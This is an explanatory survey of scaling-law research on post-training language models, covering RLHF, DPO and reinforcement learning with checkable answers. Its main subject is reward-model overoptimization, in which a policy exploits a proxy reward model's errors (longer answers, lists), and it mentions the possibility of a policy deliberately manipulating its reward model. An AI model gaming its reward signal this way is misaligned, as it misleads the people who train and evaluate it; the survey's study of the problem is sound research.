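# Scaling-law studies of reward models, preference optimization and reinforcement learning in language models

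## Post-training, scaling laws and the problem of predicting from small experiments

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token, given the text before it. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict each next token in a very large body of text as well as the budget allows. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant or a reasoner by optimizing it against human preferences or against answers that a program can check. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to training runs of different sizes, that relates a model's performance to the parameters, data or computation (compute) used. Researchers have had such curves for pretraining since 2020 and have since tried to find them for post-training, mostly with models and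 budgets far smaller than those of the leading developers.

### Three routes through post-training

Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that human judges preferred the responses of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model with 175 billion. Post-training the 175-billion-parameter version took only 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second), against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

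The method in that study was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to reproduce the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons in which only the difference between two scores matters:

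P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model being trained (the policy), scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring responses more probable.

Without a constraint, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores unreliably. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its original probability. If a prompt has only two possible responses and training moves their probabilities from 50 percent each to 90 and 10 percent, the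 KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, many studies plot their results against its square root, d, which is about 0.61 here.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can do without the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Their argument starts from a known result. If β is the strength of the KL penalty, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

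r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained policy, π_ref the starting policy and Z(x) the rescaling factor. Z(x) is hard to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is an ordinary loss on the policy itself. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) thus needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

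Reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which needs no preference data. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems. The policy generates 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt is rewarded according to whether its final answer is right. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and four of the 16 are correct, the group average is 0.25. The correct attempts then count as +0.75 and the others as −0.25, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the others less likely. Using the group average as the baseline comes from an algorithm called GRPO, which Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes as almost universal in large-scale training of reasoning models. The natural measure of success is the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that are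 correct.

This route has made post-training compute-intensive. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open reasoning model, equal to 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold rise in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. They argue that if researchers can learn whether a method works at scale only by running it at scale, most academics cannot take part.

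### What a scaling law does for pretraining

Pretraining has a convenient yardstick, the cross-entropy loss: the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power of whatever they increased, so long as nothing else was in short supply. For compute, divided in the best way between model size and data, the fit was

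L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

with C₀ a constant. The exponents for parameters and data were 0.076 and 0.095. These are small numbers: doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent.

The formula matters because it becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, which developers can extend from small runs to forecast the loss of a large one. For example, if a run with one unit of compute ends at a loss of 3.0 and the exponent is 0.050, runs with 10 and 100 units end at about 2.67 and 2.38. The line through these three points gives a forecast of about 2.12 at 1,000 units.

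Nobody derived this law from first principles, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason cross-entropy follows a power law as an open question. The case for extrapolating is that the law has held across about eight orders of magnitude of compute in Kaplan and colleagues' data.

A smooth fit can still mislead. Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token, C ≈ 6ND, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model (N) and more tokens (D). Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which means that ten times the compute should buy a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and got a different answer. They estimated the best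 split in three ways, one of which fitted the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, and the other two terms are the cost of a finite model and of finite training. All three estimates put the exponents for model size and tokens close to one half each, so both should grow about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold.

They traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of training updates shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how long it trained. A model measured partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs on less data looked worse than they were. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

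Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. For one of their three methods, the largest budget used in the fit was 3 × 10^21 operations, about 1/190 of Gopher's 5.76 × 10^23. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, write that neither of the two pretraining studies validated its predictions at larger scale. That seems too harsh on Hoffmann and colleagues, though comparing two large models can confirm only that the better split lies towards more data, and gives little evidence about the exact exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves list the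 lack of further large runs as a limitation. A later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), also disputes their parametric estimates and the confidence intervals around them.

### Three questions for a scaling law

Zheng and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on pretraining, list three questions a developer wants answered before committing a budget. The first is how good the model can get with a given amount of compute. The second is how to divide that compute between, say, a larger model and more data. The third is how to set hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each update).

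Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. Kaplan and Hoffmann agree that loss falls smoothly with compute but disagree about how to allocate it, and much of that disagreement came from a training setting. Zheng and colleagues give an example of a hyperparameter law in their work on agents that learn to play video games. For the game Craftax, they searched a grid of learning rates and batch sizes at budgets up to 10^16 operations, fitted power laws to the best settings, and used them to predict the settings for 10^17. The predicted configuration scored 63.46 at that budget, against 64.76 for the best one they found by search.

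Post-training involves more allocation choices than pretraining. In RLHF, developers have to divide a budget among the sizes of the policy and reward model, the number of preference comparisons and the length of optimization. When answers can be checked, the number of attempts per problem is another choice.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and best-of-n

Fitting a performance law for RLHF requires a measure of quality at every point of a curve, and human judgement is too expensive to use for all of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score, the gold reward, stands in for human judgement. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. The policy is optimized only against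 the score of a smaller model, called the proxy reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

Suppose the proxy gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B 1.5, while the gold model gives A 0.5 and B 1.2. Optimizing against the proxy favours A, so the gold reward ends up lower than it could have been. Researchers call it overoptimization when further optimization against the proxy lowers the gold reward.

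The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the prompt or the model. This is about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, so increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats. Best-of-n is useful for scaling studies because researchers can set the amount of optimization precisely.

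### Why post-training is harder to fit

Cross-entropy is measured in nats per token, so two teams that test on the same text with the same tokens can compare results. A reward of 1.5 in one study, however, has no fixed relation to 1.5 in another. Under Bradley-Terry, adding 100 to every score leaves every preference unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shift their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations average zero, while Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average to zero and rescale the gold scores to unit variance.

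Pass rates do have a fixed scale, but it ends at 100 percent. A pass rate of 30 percent that gained ten points with every tenfold increase in compute would reach 100 percent after seven increases and could rise no further. Khatri and colleagues found power laws less stable on such data and instead fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises towards a ceiling, the asymptote. That ceiling has to be estimated too, often from runs that have not come near it, a difficulty that Kaplan and colleagues did not face.

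Unlike a pretraining corpus, the training data in reinforcement learning also change as the model learns, because the policy generates the responses it is trained on. Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that pretraining laws carry over. It also makes runs noisier, so they repeated each configuration in their allocation experiment ten times with different random seeds. In RLHF, the reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because it was trained on responses typical of the starting policy. DPO uses a fixed dataset, but its preference pairs still reflect the responses of some earlier policy.

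In pretraining, researchers plot the same quantity that training minimizes, measured on held-out text. RLHF training instead raises a proxy for human preference, and people's preferences differ. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of other contractors with 69.6 percent. Treating a gold model's scores as the true preference removes this disagreement, but researchers then measure agreement with another model rather than with people.

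Pretraining has the same gap, since low loss was never the goal there either. For example, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3. This suggests that pretraining laws are clean partly because they predict only loss, not how useful a model with that loss will be. A post-training law usually has to predict something closer to usefulness.

### From small runs to the frontier

Most of these studies extrapolate from public experiments to frontier models in much the same way. Researchers pick an outcome and something to vary, train a series of affordable models, choose a formula that fits the results, estimate its constants, and use it to predict the outcome at a scale they have not run. Where they can afford one larger run, they check the forecast against it. The extrapolation ratio is the largest scale at which anyone tested the fit divided by the largest scale used to make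 it. For Zheng and colleagues' hyperparameter forecast in Craftax, the ratio is 10.

The forecast is based on the assumptions that the formula still holds beyond the data and that a recipe that works well at small scale also works well at large scale. Khatri and colleagues' curve describes one model on one set of training problems, so extending it predicts a longer run of that same model. To predict how a larger model will perform, researchers need another fit across model sizes.

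## OpenAI's 2022 study of reward-model overoptimization

Developers who trained language models on human preferences noticed early that a policy optimized too hard against its reward model begins to write worse responses. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe most of the evidence for this as anecdotal and name one systematic study up to that time, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. Their study contains equations for how much a given amount of optimization raises the gold reward and the point at which further optimization lowers it.

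### The experiment

The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from Ouyang and colleagues' work, and the response it scored higher always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons to train the proxies and the rest to measure validation loss, a proxy's error on comparisons outside its training set. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and a few used a 6-billion-parameter one. Both policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

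The study used two optimization methods, best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. All but one set of the PPO experiments ran without a KL penalty. For best-of-n, one large pool of responses per prompt was enough to estimate the result for every smaller n, because a response's rank in the pool determines the probability that it would score highest in a random subset of n.

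One sample question in the study is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy and ten samples, best-of-n picks "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picks a sentence about tornadoes, which has a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on single questions vary erratically, but averages over many questions form smooth curves in which the gold reward rises, flattens and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

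### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted that curve with a different formula for each optimizer. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, and R, the average gold reward relative to the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ by optimizer and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink as the policy moves away from its starting point.

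The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d* = α/(2β), and putting that back into the formula gives R* = α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d* = α/β − 1, or d* = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance the bracket in the formula equals β, so R* = βd*. (The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted maxima for best-of-n gives the maximum score as α/(2β), but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

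Suppose best-of-n has the invented coefficients α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The gold reward peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats or about 147 samples. At 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gold reward is 3 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so drawing 150 times as many samples would lose a quarter of the gain.

Now suppose reinforcement learning has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. Then α/β is 3, the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats, and the gold reward there is 0.2 × 7.4 ≈ 1.5. If β were 0.15, α/β would be 4, the peak would move to d ≈ 20, or about 400 nats, and its height would double to 3.0. The same cut in β would raise the best-of-n peak by only a third. The location of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest error in a fitted coefficient causes a large error in the forecast of when to stop training.

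Gao and colleagues chose both formulas empirically, trying several and keeping those that fitted and extrapolated best. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the origin, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), which has an extra constant, but the best fits had a small γ, which makes it almost the same as the logarithmic formula. The infinite slope matters little for forecasting a peak, since peaks in reinforcement learning lie far from the origin.

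It matters more for one use that Gao and colleagues make of the law. In practice developers often collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, and α and β stay the same throughout, adding up the stages gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra reward is βd log k. The formula also moves the peak k times further out and makes it k times higher. This can't continue for large k, because each stage eventually becomes too short for the law to describe. Gao and colleagues expect such a limit but did not run the repeated version, so they deduced the benefit of retraining from the law rather than measuring it.

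### How the coefficients change

With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α barely depended on proxy size, so Gao and colleagues used the same α for every proxy and let only β vary. Because β follows a scaling law, a developer could fit it on a few small reward models and estimate its value for a larger one.

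Gao and colleagues also trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but excluded them after finding that they performed close to chance and did not fit the trend. That is reasonable, since there is little to learn from optimizing against a model that can barely tell good responses from bad. The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. If β kept falling linearly with the logarithm of proxy size, it would reach zero at some finite size, and the law would then predict no overoptimization however long training ran. The trend must therefore bend somewhere beyond the data, but the study does not show where.

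Varying the amount of data gave less regular results. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size had a validation loss close to chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster, but they did not need noticeably less data to start improving. Gao and colleagues say this last result contradicts other internal OpenAI findings and may be peculiar to their set-up.

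They also checked whether the small datasets simply gave the proxies too few training steps. A model that gives each answer a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693 on this measure. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 barely lowered it, to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β did not follow a clean curve as the dataset grew. Gao and colleagues gave no formula for this relationship; Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues' results are evidence against using validation loss as a fine-grained guide to robustness. Among their 44-million-parameter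 reward models, which differed only in random seed, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization in this study. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy did not find the proxy's weak spots sooner, though one might have expected it to. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend, and they describe their exploration as brief.

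The standard KL penalty raised the proxy reward the policy reached at any given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults.

### The forecast at 60,000 samples

Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), on data they had not used to choose it. This is a more demanding test than fitting a formula to all of the data and reporting how well it fits, as many scaling studies do. They chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and compared the new gold rewards with a curve fitted only to the earlier range. They report that the laws make accurate predictions, and they call this a true advance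 prediction because they chose the formula before anyone had seen the later data.

The forecast extrapolated by a factor of 60 in the number of samples, about 1.7 in KL divergence and only 1.3 in d, the variable that the law uses. Best-of-n cannot go much further with a reasonable amount of computation. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 samples, and generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took them about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

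The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the low-KL part of their runs and checked it against the high-KL part, but they had chosen the formula after looking at the full curves. They had also rejected log(1 + d) partly because it extrapolated badly, so the test had already influenced their choice of formula.

### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

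Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence they plot for best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, rather than measuring it. Many studies treat this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the better response's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

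The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For this bound to be small at n = 60,000, δ must be far below one in seven billion. A paragraph of text easily meets this condition, but a short answer such as "A sponge" does not, so on prompts with such answers the 10 nats in Gao and colleagues' test overstate how far the policy moved. This does not affect their forecast, because d in their formula depends only on n, and they correctly predicted the gold reward at a value of n that they had not tried.

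Best-of-n and reinforcement learning are hard to compare by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n stays close to what the starting policy would have written. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n curves end near 8 nats, while they cut off their PPO curves at 150. They also calculated PPO's divergence differently, estimating it from samples as half the average squared log-ratio of the new and old probabilities.

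Gao and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence is an inadequate measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods. Policy changes unrelated to reward can increase KL divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL divergence. A developer therefore cannot use a KL limit that was safe for best-of-n as a stopping point for PPO.

Gao and colleagues also used the proxy reward to measure the amount of optimization. By this measure the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning begins with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and later peaks at a higher gold reward. Developers can always see the proxy reward, but the study failed to model it. A straight line in d looked plausible for best-of-n but fitted badly because the true curve bends slightly, and extrapolations for both methods fell below the proxy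 rewards observed later. The study therefore has a law only for the gold reward, which developers in real training cannot observe cheaply.

### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues connect their results to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One version of it, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing more than noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The average gold reward among responses with a proxy reward of p is then

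p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If X has variance 1 and Z has variance 0.25, the fraction is 0.8, and responses with a proxy reward of 2 have an average gold reward of 1.6. Selecting for a high proxy reward therefore selects for both high gold reward and errors that raise the score, in proportion to their variances.

The fraction is always positive, so under this model a higher proxy reward always means a higher gold reward on average, though the gain is smaller than the proxy indicates. Regressional Goodhart alone therefore can't produce the downturn in Gao and colleagues' curves. Either the errors don't have the assumed form or something else causes the downturn. The proof covers normal errors and small bounded ones, but heavy-tailed errors may behave differently.

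Gao and colleagues think overoptimization is mostly extremal Goodhart, in which optimization carries the policy to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, and the difference between α and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart. This interpretation would explain why larger proxies, which presumably generalize better, have a smaller β. But it assumes that the proxy reward rises linearly with d, which they found to be only roughly true, so the fits don't establish it.

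The study's scaling laws do not account for the possibility that a policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton judged their models too weak to do this and warned that the laws may break down for stronger ones.

### A model in place of people

The most obvious objection to the study is that its gold reward model isn't a person. For the riddle about holes, best-of-n with 30,000 samples chose an answer about potholes. The gold model gave that answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, so the study's standard counts the pothole answer as an improvement.

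Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that its synthetic design excludes the gap between labels and what people want. They add that the design may not transfer to real settings because reward models tend to resemble one another. Their gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture, and the experiment cannot detect a mistake that both models make.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons. They then evaluated the resulting policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not been trained on them. After reinforcement learning, the policies showed more overoptimization when judged by PaLM 2, so a gold model that resembles its proxies probably makes overoptimization look milder than it is.

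The labels in Gao and colleagues' study were also cleaner than real ones. They had tried drawing labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but dropped this because the results were noisier. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of their labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They used open Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. As in Gao and colleagues' study, more data and larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and further optimization made overoptimization worse. With clean labels, they found overoptimization hard to see within their 12,500 samples, which suggests that label noise makes the gold reward peak earlier.

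*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for OPT models, with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, so the shape of the curve doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. The equations have been tested less. Coste and colleagues call their reproduction qualitative and report no fitted values of α and β, so it can't confirm that the coefficients change with size as they did in the original.

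### Ensembles as a remedy

Gao and colleagues left open how to make reward models harder to overoptimize, other than by making them larger or giving them more data. To address this, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores. They compared using the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five scores.

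Suppose the five models score one response 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all score another 1.2. The first response has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2, because of a single outlier. The second has the higher minimum, 1.2 to 0.9, and the higher penalized mean, 1.2 to 1.08, if the penalty is half the variance. Taking the minimum or penalizing the variance therefore lowers the reward when the models disagree.

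With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under either cautious rule, while taking the plain mean still led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The final gold reward was up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model on clean labels and about 75 percent higher on noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward significantly. The advantage held for proxies from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and increasing the ensemble from four members to five helped little.

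Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size let them separate variation due to the random seed in pretraining from variation due to the random seed in fine-tuning.

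The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution but disagreed on the responses that optimization selected. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time, on both summarization and dialogue. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed did better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed. With the largest models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 90 percent of the time with a pretraining-seed ensemble, 87.3 percent with a fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 85.3 percent with a single reward model.

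Even the better ensembles failed when all their members had the same bias. In the dialogue task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The ensemble members did not disagree about these changes, so neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing variance could have detected them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near their training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

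Differences between the two studies probably explain much of their disagreement. Coste and colleagues added noise by flipping labels at random, which leaves no consistent pattern for the five models to learn, and an ensemble is good at cancelling such errors. Human raters have consistent tastes, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, and every model trained on their choices learns these tastes. Since real preference data come from people, Eisenstein and colleagues' result is the better guide to practice. In terms of Gao and colleagues' law, an ensemble should lower β, but not to zero.

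Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and most later work has focused on ensembles that need less. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, a single network with three output heads reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging reward models, lists other methods that fine-tune a small set of added parameters for each member, average the members' parameters, or route each prompt to specialized parts of one model. Most of these methods save compute by sharing a pretrained network, but such sharing also led the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' weaker ensembles to make similar errors.

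## Overoptimization in direct preference methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with DPO and two related methods and found that quality rises and then falls as KL divergence grows. This overoptimization wasn't obvious in advance, because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

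### How β sets the KL budget

Take a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. The margin

Δ = log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO minimizes the average over all pairs of

L = −log σ(βΔ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Before training, Δ is zero for every pair and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

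The quantity βΔ replaces the difference between two reward scores, and under Bradley-Terry a difference of 2 means an 88 percent preference. With β = 0.5, the policy reaches that difference at Δ = 4. With β = 0.1 it needs Δ = 20, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from its starting point, which is why researchers describe it as a large KL budget. The budget is not a hard limit, because the loss doesn't include the KL divergence of the policy's own responses. How far the policy moves also depends on the model, the data and the length of training.

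β also affects the size of each update, because the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats these as two separate roles. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), a study of DPO on mathematics problems, kept the first updates similar by cutting the learning rate tenfold whenever β rose tenfold. A higher β then made training steadier but could limit the accuracy the model reached.

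DPO belongs to a family of methods that minimize g(βΔ) for some convex function g, and Rafailov and colleagues compared three of them:

- DPO: g(z) = −log σ(z)
- identity preference optimization (IPO): g(z) = (z − 1)²
- sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC): g(z) = max(0, 1 − z)

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin z grows, though ever more slowly, so training always has some incentive to widen the margin. Once z reaches 1, SLiC's loss is flat and IPO's starts to rise. The paper that introduced IPO argued that DPO's loss does not effectively enforce the KL constraint.

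### The curves

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They then trained each model on 92,000 pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset for one epoch (one pass through the pairs), using each of the three losses with seven values of β, 63 combinations in all. To measure quality, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts, at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training.

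With all three losses, increasing the KL budget first raised the win rate and then lowered it. Within single runs at the wider budgets, the win rate was highest after only 25 percent of the data and then declined while KL divergence kept rising. (An appendix caption instead ties the early decline to low budgets, which doesn't fit the main text.) With so few checkpoints, the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. Still, the decline began before the policy had trained on most of the pairs even once, so it cannot come from memorizing repeated examples.

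At the same β, IPO ended with a lower KL divergence than the other two losses and overoptimized less, hardly at all with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst under every loss. It moved much further from its starting point than the larger models at the same β, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately.

Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference, while a larger proxy reward model delayed the peak. In DPO a single network is both policy and reward model, so their result for proxies suggests that its size should matter. However, the sizes of the policy and reward model cannot be varied separately, and three sizes are too few to extrapolate the effect.

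### What the fit can establish

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with OpenAI's reinforcement learning formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the β in the DPO loss. The formula gives zero at d = 0, but the fine-tuned model already wins some comparisons there, so R makes sense only as a gain over that starting level. Unlike Gao and colleagues' gold model, GPT-4 does not share an architecture and training history with the models it judges.

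Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the law. Their law for best-of-n, d(α − βd), is itself a quadratic in d, so the DPO data cannot distinguish between their two laws.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the win rate peaks 10 points above its starting level at d = 5. The logarithmic formula with that peak has α ≈ 5.22 and β = 2, and the quadratic is d(4 − 0.4d). Between d = 3 and d = 7, the two curves differ by less than a point. A win rate near 50 percent measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, and Rafailov and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed. Noise would therefore hide the difference. At d = 10, however, the logarithmic curve is 6 points above the starting level, while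 the quadratic has fallen back to it. The choice of formula therefore matters most for forecasts beyond the data, and Rafailov and colleagues did not test any such forecast.

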